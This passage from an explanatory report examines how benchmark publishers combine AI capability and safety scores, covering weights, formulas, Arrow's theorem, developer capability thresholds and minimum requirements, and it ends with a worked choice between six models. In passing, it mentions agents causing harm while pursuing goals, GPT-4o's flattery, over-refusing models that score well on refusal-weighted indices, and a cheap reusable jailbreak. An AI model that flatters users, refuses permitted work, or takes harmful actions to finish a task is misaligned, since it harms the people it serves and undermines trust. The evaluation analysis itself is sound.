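Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. No model beats another on both, so their ranking depends on how the publisher combines the scores.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Some tests produce percentages and others produce ratings, grades or costs in dollars. An attack success rate of 12% converts easily to a resistance score of 88, but other conversions involve more judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies, converts the letters A, B, C, D and F to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The step from D to F therefore counts as much as the step from A to B, though a reader might think the step to F matters more.

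AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, produces an Elo rating. On this scale, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. Artificial Analysis converts the rating for use in the index, cutting off anything below 0 or above 1:

scaled score = (Elo − 500) / 2,000

Claude Sonnet 5.5's October 2026 rating of 1,812 becomes 0.656. The divisor of 2,000 affects how much the benchmark counts in the index. If the firm had divided by 1,000 instead, a gap between two ratings would count for twice as much until one of them reached the cut-off, even with the same official weight for the benchmark.

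Another common method rescales each measure so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 100. Of the three invented models, Powerful has the highest average on the original scores, at 72.5. After rescaling, Powerful has 100 for capability and 0 for safety, Cautious has the reverse, and both average 50. Balanced has 34.3 for capability and 66.7 for safety, which average 50.5, so it now ranks first.

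With this method, adding an uncompetitive model can also change the winner. Suppose a fourth model enters with a capability score of 65 and a safety score of 10. Powerful no longer has the worst safety score, so its rescaled safety score rises from 0 to 57, and it wins again with an average of 79 to Balanced's 60. Fixed limits, like those in the Elo formula, avoid this problem.

For security tests, the publisher also has to decide how many attack attempts the score should cover. In the earlier example of repeated attacks, two models looked nearly equal over a single attempt but very different over 100. Once averaged with capability, a single-attempt score would barely separate the two models, while a 100-attempt score could decide which one ranks higher.

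### Choosing the weights

If safety has a weight of w, the weighted mean is:

(1 − w) × capability + w × safety

With equal weights, Powerful scores 72.5, Balanced 71 and Cautious 70. If safety gets 70% of the weight, Cautious leads with 74, ahead of Balanced with 70.6 and Powerful with 63.5. Powerful ranks first when the safety weight is below about 53.5%, Cautious ranks first above about 54.5%, and Balanced ranks first only between the two. A publisher who chose 50% and one who chose 55% would probably both describe their weights as roughly equal, but the first would recommend Powerful and the second Cautious.

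The safety score is usually an average too, and its weights matter as much. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors accounted for most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. They also warn that safety benchmarks often duplicate one another. If an index gave equal weight to five tests of refusal and one of truthfulness, refusal would make up five-sixths of the safety score, even if nobody had intended that.

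An average can also hide a serious weakness. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the models' mean safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. But the average across models was 95.7% on misinformation and only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, so a bank worried about impersonation would learn little from the overall figure.

Equal weights are a popular default. The research group EuroSafeAI, for example, scores each dimension from 0 to 100 and weights them equally in an overall grade, according to its *Research Output*. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they imply that a point on any dimension is worth the same as a point on any other.

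### Choosing the formula

The arithmetic mean is the most familiar formula, but a publisher could also use the geometric mean or the minimum. For capability c and safety s, with equal weights, these are:

arithmetic mean = (c + s) / 2

geometric mean = √(c × s)

minimum = the lower of c and s

| Formula | Powerful | Balanced | Cautious | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 72.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | Powerful |
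| Geometric mean, equal weights | 68.9 | 71.0 | 69.3 | Balanced |
| Minimum | 50 | 70 | 60 | Balanced |
| Arithmetic mean, safety weighs 70% | 63.5 | 70.6 | 74.0 | Cautious |

The formulas differ in how much a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other. To tie with Balanced under the arithmetic mean, a model with a perfect 100 for capability would need a safety score of only 42, because a point of capability always makes up for a point of safety. It would need 50.4 under the geometric mean and 70 under the minimum.

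The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, so a model whose safety score halves would have to double its capability score to keep the same overall score. A model that scores zero for safety gets zero overall, however capable it is. The harmonic mean, the formula behind R-Judge's F1 score, is somewhat stricter, and the perfectly capable model would need a safety score of 55 under it.

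If the index is the minimum of the two scores, a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other, but the higher score is discarded. If Balanced's capability rose from 72 to 95, its index would still be 70, its safety score. Its developer would have no reason to report the improvement, and a buyer would not see it in the index.

The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the capability test is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A publisher could reasonably count 25% as zero. The three capability scores would then be 93.3, 62.7 and 46.7, and Powerful would win on the geometric mean too, with 68.3 to Balanced's 66.2. Anyone who prefers the geometric mean because it penalizes imbalance therefore also has to justify where zero is set on each scale.

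### What counts in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27. It is a weighted arithmetic mean of these parts:

| Category | Parts and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
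| General, 25% | HLE-Diamond 10%, AA-Omniscience accuracy 10%, AA-Omniscience non-hallucination 5% |

The non-hallucination score is 1 minus the hallucination rate, so a model that never guesses wrongly gets full marks. AutomationBench-AA also takes some account of behaviour. It has 657 office workflows in simulated business software, and a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any of that task's guardrails. Otherwise, its score is the share of the task's objectives it completed. None of the nine benchmarks tests resistance to jailbreaks or whether a model gives in to a mistaken user.

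At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, and Gemini 4 Argon had 50. Opus's hallucination rate was 50% and Argon's was 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Argon was far better on this part of the index but well behind on the rest. Whether Argon would overtake Opus depends on how heavily the index weights non-hallucination.

At a weight of 5%, non-hallucination contributes 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 points, to Opus's score and 0.05 × 96, or 4.8 points, to Argon's. The remaining 55.5 and 45.2 points come from the other 95% of the index. Dividing by 0.95 gives the two models' averages on everything else, 58.4 and 47.6. If the non-hallucination weight is w and the other weights shrink in proportion, the scores are:

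Opus 5.5 = 58.4 × (1 − w) + 50 × w

Argon = 47.6 × (1 − w) + 96 × w

They are equal when 10.8 × (1 − w) = 46 × w, so the weight w is about 19%. The table also includes Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced the day after the index came out. Carbon had an index of 59 and a hallucination rate of 11%.

| Weight of non-hallucination | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
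| 0% | 58.4 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| 5% (actual) | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| 10% | 57.6 | 52.4 | 60.6 |
| 19% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| 30% | 55.9 | 62.1 | 66.9 |

The published inputs are rounded to whole numbers, so the true crossing point for Opus and Argon could be anywhere from 17% to 21%. Argon's figures are consistent with one another, since 48% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate on the other 52% of questions imply a Net Score of about 46, which Artificial Analysis published. The inputs also go out of date quickly. By November 17, Opus 5.5 scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If Argon's score was still 50, the crossing point had moved to just over 20%.

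The calculation also assumes the models would stay the same. If hallucination counted for a fifth of a prominent index, Anthropic would have a stronger reason to train Opus to admit ignorance, and the gap might close.

Carbon's lead depended on a much smaller weight, the 5% given to hallucination rate. Its lower rate was worth about 2 points more than Opus's, while its overall lead was only 1 point. Without that part of the index, Opus would probably have stayed first, though rounding leaves some doubt. Journalists use the index to name a leader, as Franzen (2026) did on the day of the announcement in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, so the 5% weight probably determined which model the headline named.

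Even the two parts of AA-Omniscience can rank models differently depending on how they are combined. Opus had a slightly higher Net Score than Argon, 48 to 46, which implies that Opus answered about 65% of the questions correctly. The index uses the same answers but gives accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination. This puts Argon ahead, with a weighted average of 64 to about 60 for Opus.

A new version of an index can change the results as much as new weights can. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September on the previous version of its index. Under version 5, Astra led by seven points, and the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis replaced several benchmarks and revised the index's weights at the same time, so these figures don't show which change was responsible.

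A higher weight for non-hallucination would also raise the scores of models that rarely hallucinate but know very little. LFM3-1.7B, the phone-sized model with a hallucination rate of 8%, is one example. It would earn 92 out of 100 on that part, which is worth 4.6 points at the present weight but would be worth about 17.5 at 19%. With an arithmetic mean, a model gets those points even if it does badly on everything else.

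### A separate index for safety

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which combines five evaluations. Four are the firm's versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is its own test of whether a model still refuses when the tester uses common techniques for getting around refusals. The leaderboard listed 56 models at launch.

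Each model faces harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, in what Artificial Analysis calls a "refusal-weighted mean". In the simplest version of such a formula, with a weight of w for refusals, this would be:

w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × rate of answering harmless requests

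Artificial Analysis gives refusals the greater weight because the harms it covers are so serious. The choice makes sense for those harms, but it also favors a model that refuses everything over one that answers everything. Under the simple weighted average, where w is the weight on refusals, the first model would score 100 × w, which is more than 50 for any w above one half, and the second would score less than 50. If w were 0.7, a model that refused everything would score 70, the same as one that refused 70% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones. A geometric mean would give the model that refused everything a score of zero.

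Artificial Analysis worked with industry partners to choose the harms the index covers, all of which almost everybody condemns and none of which has a legitimate use. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. The firm also published a wider list of risks, drawn up with NVIDIA, Microsoft and others, which puts sycophancy, deception and dark patterns under "Human-AI interaction", a category marked as future scope. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 would therefore not have affected the model's score on the index.

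Artificial Analysis has also put off covering malicious tool calls, which are harmful actions that an agent takes through other software. The gap is notable because the company introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. A refusal test measures whether a model will answer a dangerous request, but it gives little information about what an agent will do on its own to finish a legitimate task.

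Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without the filters that proprietary services can include, and a ranking that combined the Safety Index with the Intelligence Index would reflect that difference. If a company added its own filters to an open-weight model, its product might be considerably safer than the combined score indicated and almost as capable.

Artificial Analysis plots the Safety Index against the Intelligence Index on a chart rather than merging them, and does the same for refusal rates. It treats its Openness Index similarly. For that index, it awards up to 18 points for factors such as a model's licence and the release of its training data, then rescales the total to 100. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gets 15 points, or 83 after rescaling, but scores only 14 on the Intelligence Index. A chart of openness against intelligence shows both scores and marks the "most attractive quadrant".

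A reader can use a chart like this to discard any model that another beats on both scores, without choosing weights. That can shorten a list of 56 models considerably. It would not help narrow down Powerful, Balanced and Cautious, because none of them beats another on both scores.

### Scores that do merge the two

One early example is the Dynascore, from the evaluation platform Dynaboard. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2021, before ChatGPT, for systems that did tasks such as answering questions and classifying text. It combined accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness, and robustness to small changes in wording into one score. Fairness and robustness were the parts closest to safety, and the score did not include a jailbreak test.

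The Dynascore put these different measures on one scale using the marginal rate of substitution, an economics term for how much of one good a person would give up to get more of another. Ma and colleagues estimated this rate between accuracy and each of the other measures from the systems on the leaderboard, and users could then change the weights. This is more principled than treating a megabyte as equal to a percentage point, but the estimates describe how the measures vary among existing systems, which may differ from the trades users would accept. The estimates can also change when a new system joins the leaderboard.

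The mean score on HELM Arabic combines capability and safety more simply. If the mean includes all seven tests with equal weight, safety makes up one-seventh of it, or about 14%. A model whose safety score fell from 90 to 20 would lose 10 points overall, and could offset that loss by gaining about 12 points on each of the other six tests.

Credo AI, which sells software for governing the use of AI, has a Model Trust Scores leaderboard that gives models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 a capability score, a safety score and an overall score. The scores vary with the user's industry. The company first screens out models that fail a customer's basic requirements. In the capability and safety scores, it then gives more weight to the benchmarks it judges more relevant to a particular use. It also considers cost and speed. The scores are intended for corporate governance teams and the staff who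 carry out their decisions.

Credo AI gives written reasons for its relevance judgements, so a customer can dispute them. It rates MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure, as extremely relevant to the safety of a system that manages investments. It rates FailSafeQA, which checks whether answers stick to the documents supplied, as highly relevant to predicting risks for hospital patients. A hospital might reasonably doubt that rating, because FailSafeQA's questions concern financial documents. Few benchmarks focus on a specific industry, as Credo AI acknowledges, and no choice of weights can make up for a missing test.

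Some composite scores come close to combining capability and safety. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released the second version of its Decision Index, for models that choose between given answers and state their confidence. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, and the model's confidence moves the score within each half, so a confident mistake scores lower than a hesitant one. The first version also included WildGuardTest, a test of recognising harmful requests and replies, but the firm dropped it because most models did so well that it no longer separated them. A composite can lose its safety component simply because the test has become too easy.

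Buyers can also get personalised rankings that leave out safety. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offered a recommender that matched models to a user's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. Adding a safety setting would be technically easy now that the firm has a Safety Index, but it would reflect only the harms that index covers.

### The objection that weights are value judgements

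Nobody can measure the correct weight for safety in a combined index, because it depends on how much harm a failure does, who is harmed and how much their interests count. Stanford HAI notes that no established framework exists for deciding how much accuracy to give up for safety. A publisher who sets the weight at 30% is therefore expressing an opinion, even though the number looks like a measurement.

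How much weight to give safety is a matter of opinion, and leaving safety out doesn't avoid that. An index with no jailbreak test gives jailbreaks a weight of zero, which few buyers would defend. The weights given to different capabilities are also opinions, since a law firm might not care about coding or science.

A publisher can also show how much the choice of weights matters by reporting the range of weights over which each model wins. For Opus and Argon, a reader who would give hallucination less than about a sixth of the index can be confident that Opus ranks higher without choosing an exact weight. For the three invented models, the publisher would warn that the winner changes twice between weights of 53% and 55%.

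It also helps if the weight stands for something that people can investigate. The chance of usable harmful help, as explained earlier, depends both on whether a model gives in and on how competent it is. With capability c and safety s as fractions between 0 and 1, one could subtract that chance from the model's usefulness:

net value = c − k × c × (1 − s)

Here k is the harm from misuse relative to the benefit from ordinary work, adjusted for how often each kind of request arrives. If k is 1, the net value is c × s, which ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean, so Balanced ranks first. Powerful ranks first if k is below about 0.89, and Cautious does if k is above 1.25. Once k exceeds 2, making Powerful more capable lowers its net value, because half of all attacks on it succeed and the added capability would give those attackers more help. None of the three standard formulas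 can produce that result, since extra capability never lowers a mean or a minimum. The net-value formula is crude, and general capability is only a stand-in for competence at harmful tasks. But people can use evidence on incidents and losses to argue about k, which is harder to do with a bare percentage.

Letting each user choose the weights, as the Dynascore did, seems to answer the objection most directly. It works well when the user is the one harmed by a failure, as when a law firm relies on cases the model invented. With misuse, the customer benefits from a capable model while strangers may suffer the fraud or cyberattack, so a customer who considers only its own interests will set the safety weight too low.

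## When are minimum requirements better than a single score?

Unlike any averaging formula, a minimum requirement can make up for a customer who gives misuse too little weight, because a model has to meet the requirement however well it does on everything else. Such requirements are most useful when a failure could be catastrophic or would harm people who had no part in choosing the model. A weighted score is better for differences that a buyer can sensibly trade off, such as a few more correct answers against a few more invented ones.

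### Different users and different harms

A published index has only one set of weights, but its users would choose different ones. A law firm worries about invented cases, for example, and a bank about instructions hidden in emails. The same failure rate can also lead to very different amounts of harm. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That ratio rests on rough assumptions about usage. A parent choosing a chatbot would care about the failure rate, while a health ministry would care about the total harm.

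Yu and colleagues also estimated what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo. They multiplied the model's failure rate on the HarmBench test (0.6%), the share of queries that try this kind of attack (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to legal action (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the average damages (about $31,600):

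0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,600 ≈ $13,700 a year

For a platform with a million daily users, the same 0.6% could cost a hundred to a thousand times as much. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, but a company can weigh such a cost against what the model earns, so averaging the two makes sense.

Under an arithmetic mean, a large enough gain in coding could make up for an increase in a model's help with biological weapons. Safety engineers don't usually allow that kind of exchange. They use standards such as Safety Integrity Levels to set a maximum probability of dangerous failure, and a factory can't meet the limit for a press's guard by making the press faster.

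A single score also gives developers a target. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it, and safety benchmarks are easy to prepare for. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed use fixed, predefined data, and 68% test only single-turn exchanges. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on benchmark data as a form of election manipulation, in which a developer picks datasets to put its model in first place.

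A developer can train for a minimum requirement just as narrowly as for a single score. But separate minimums do limit one kind of gaming, because the developer can't skip the parts that are hard to improve and work only on the easiest one, as it could to raise an average.

### What Arrow's theorem proves about benchmarks

Rankings built from many tests can also be unstable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which average the models' scores, from ordinal ones, which use only how the models rank on each task. HELM, an ordinal benchmark, ranked models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks.

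In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models compete on nine tasks, and then a fourth model, D, joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B tie with 10 wins each and C has 7. Afterwards B has 19, A has 16 and C has 9. (Zhang and Hardt mistakenly print 17 for A, which doesn't affect the order.) Adding D does not change the order of A, B and C on any task. B moves ahead only because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on six. B now ranks first, though A still beats it on six of the nine tasks.

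Choosing a cleverer rule can't remove every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet certain reasonable conditions all at once. For benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt state them roughly as follows:

- No single task dictates the overall order.
- If every task puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, whichever other models take part.
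- The method works for every possible combination of task rankings, with at least three models and three tasks.

Win rate breaks the condition about other models. But the theorem covers only ordinal benchmarks, as Zhang and Hardt say, so it doesn't rule out a weighted mean such as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. It also doesn't show how often an ordinal ranking will be wrong in practice.

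Zhang and Hardt's other main result is empirical. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, overall rankings tended to shift more under supposedly irrelevant changes when the individual tasks ranked the models more differently. On two measures of rank change, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.77 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 and 0.50 for ordinal ones. In over half of the ordinal benchmarks, adding other models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the ranking.

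These figures describe bad cases, because Zhang and Hardt used software to search for the most disruptive changes it could find. For cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's answer key with random labels. That shrinks every gap between models on the task, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. The search could cut a task's weight by 99%, a change few publishers would call irrelevant, so the cardinal result mostly confirms that rankings depend on the weights.

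Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues are more optimistic in *Beyond Arrow* (2026). They point out that real tests don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so Arrow's conditions can be compatible in practice. Using HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, they compared models two at a time and favored the one that did better on more metrics. In formal logic, this produced a cycle in which GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one. But 94% of the combinations they tried gave a consistent order, compared with 67% for random rankings.

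Consistency depended on what the metrics measured. The order was always consistent with three versions of accuracy, and consistent 81% of the time with accuracy, running time and output length. Capability and safety tests are probably closer to the second set, since they often rank models differently. However, Gordienko and colleagues didn't include any safety metrics.

When no consistent order exists, they recommend shortlisting the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. Of 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 gave a clear winner without one. For 18 of the other 19, the shortlist still excluded some models. Someone who only needs to choose a model can therefore usually do so without a full ranking.

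### Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

Leading developers already link capability and safety with a rule instead of a formula. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

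Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, had a similar rule. The company could deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if stronger protections, called ASL-3, were in place and a further assessment confirmed that the model didn't need more protection. Twelve companies have published policies of this general kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

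Under these rules, unlike in an average, extra dangerous capability raises the standard that the safeguards have to meet.

OpenAI applied the rule to its Astra model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed that Astra could do this, but it tightened security, paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls, and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

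Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. (Astra was not involved in that breach.) Safeguards that add this much overhead give a company a reason to decide that a model falls just below the line.

Anthropic has acknowledged that incentive. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, it was one of the company's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Anthropic also argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down for safeguards while rivals didn't. The company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. But it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and it turned some stricter security requirements into recommendations for the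 whole industry. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, though they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was then one of its thresholds. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one. It revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. Some of these changes may well be improvements, but a requirement that the developer sets, interprets and revises is weaker than one that an outsider controls.

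### Dangerous ability against compliance

An outsider could apply a similar rule to models from several companies. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (FAR.AI, 2025) proposes measuring each model's dangerous abilities with its safeguards removed, and how often it complies with dangerous requests with them in place. Companies mostly reported one or the other, and FAR.AI argues that neither is enough alone. A model may look safe only because it is weak, in which case the same safeguards could fail badly on its successor.

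FAR.AI tried the idea on four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated ability from WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. For illustration, it drew the lines at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance:

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | FAR.AI's reading |
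|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Suitable for controlled access if the model's parameters stay secure |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Lower risk |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Lower risk |

GPT-4o and o1 score similarly on ability, and o1 and Gemini score similarly on compliance, so either column alone would put o1 in the wrong group. The difference in ability between o1 and Gemini matters because someone who stole o1's parameters and removed its refusals would have a more knowledgeable assistant than if they had done the same with Gemini.

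FAR.AI calls both thresholds arbitrary, but the result is more sensitive to the ability threshold. Any compliance limit between 15% and 50% would sort these four models the same way, while lowering the ability threshold from 60% to 50% would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the high-ability group. The models are now old, and multiple-choice questions only roughly indicate whether someone could make a weapon, so the method is more interesting than the verdicts.

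In July 2026 FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with its leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that other developers already use defences against all of them. Failing therefore means that a developer hasn't adopted protections its competitors have, though passing doesn't show that a model is secure. Grok 4.5 had a reusable jailbreak for cyberattacks at an estimated cost of $24, and some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

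FAR.AI argues for a minimum because attackers can choose which model to use. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so better safeguards on the strongest model do little for the public while a similarly capable one is easy to break. Unlike a leaderboard, which mainly rewards the top developer, a minimum puts pressure on the lowest-ranked one to improve. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

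### A worked choice between six models

Suppose an insurance company wants an agent to read claims emails and update records. It has two scores for each of six hypothetical models. Capability is the share of typical tasks the agent completes, and resistance is the share of 100 prompt injection scenarios in which it withstands all ten attempts.

The company first checks that both scores come from the set-up it would actually use. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record details such as the access date, system prompt and version of the judge, which makes this much easier. One model, Alder, has a published capability of 88%, but the tester ran it at maximum effort without filters. The company reruns the test at its own settings and gets 79%. It then sets a minimum of 90% for resistance:

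| Model | Capability | Resistance | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 95% | 84% | 89.5 | Below the minimum |
| Alder | 79% | 97% | 88 | Kept |
| Cedar | 82% | 92% | 87 | Kept |
| Dogwood | 77% | 95% | 86 | Alder is better on both |
| Elm | 74% | 98% | 86 | Kept |
| Fir | 71% | 91% | 81 | Alder, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm are better on both |

The company rejects Birch, despite its having the highest average, because attackers would get through in 16 of the 100 scenarios. It then drops any model that another beats on both scores, which removes Dogwood and Fir. Without the rerun, Alder would have appeared to beat Cedar on both scores, and the company would have dropped Cedar by mistake.

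Of the three remaining models, Alder completes about 3 fewer tasks per 100 than Cedar but allows 5 fewer successful attacks. Elm completes 5 fewer tasks than Alder and prevents only one more attack. Most insurers would probably pick Alder, unless Cedar were much cheaper.

The company should also allow for error. With only 100 scenarios, a score of 92% is consistent with a true rate from about 85% to 96%, so Cedar may not meet the minimum. Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing the safety margins that engineers use, because a benchmark covers only some of the ways a system can fail. If the company required the bottom of the range to reach 90%, Cedar would fail, but Alder and Elm would still pass.

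This procedure avoids the instability in Zhang and Hardt's example. A seventh model could remove Alder from the list by beating it on both scores, but it could not change how Alder compares with Cedar. The drawback is that the procedure doesn't produce a full ranking.

Ruling out only the models that another model beats on every score also works less well when there are many scores. If scores were independent, comparing 56 models on two of them would leave about 5 that no other model beats on both, and comparing them on three would leave about 11. A buyer with many concerns is therefore better off setting minimums for most of them and comparing the remaining models on one or two scores.

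### Objections to minimum requirements

A minimum requirement can be as arbitrary as a weight in a single score. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed method for judging whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Written requirements can also be vague. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance would meet OpenAI's standard for High capability.

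This objection is correct, but it is a smaller problem for minimums than for weights. A security officer can draw on experience to dispute a rule that attackers may succeed in no more than 10 of 100 scenarios, whereas few people have any basis for saying that safety deserves 30% of an index. As with weights, a publisher can show how much the choice matters. For the insurance company, any minimum above 84% and up to 92% gives the same shortlist. FAR.AI's approach of requiring what competitors already do is even less arbitrary, but it shows only what is achievable, so the standard would be poor if every developer had poor defences.

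A pass mark also hides differences among the models that pass. Cedar and Elm both meet the minimum, but attackers succeed four times as often against Cedar. If buyers see only "pass", developers have little reason to improve beyond the minimum. Publishing the scores next to the verdict mostly solves this, provided the test can still distinguish between good models. FAR.AI's cost estimate, for example, can't distinguish between the two strongest models it covers.

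The most practical objection is that people will rank models by whichever number comes first on the page, as headlines about the Intelligence Index suggest. A publisher could respond by giving a capability rank only to models that meet the minimum and listing the others below without one. Birch would then have no rank, so a reader who looked only at the top line would not mistake it for the best choice. The publisher should still print Birch's capability score, because governments have particular reason to watch a model that is both highly capable and easy to attack.
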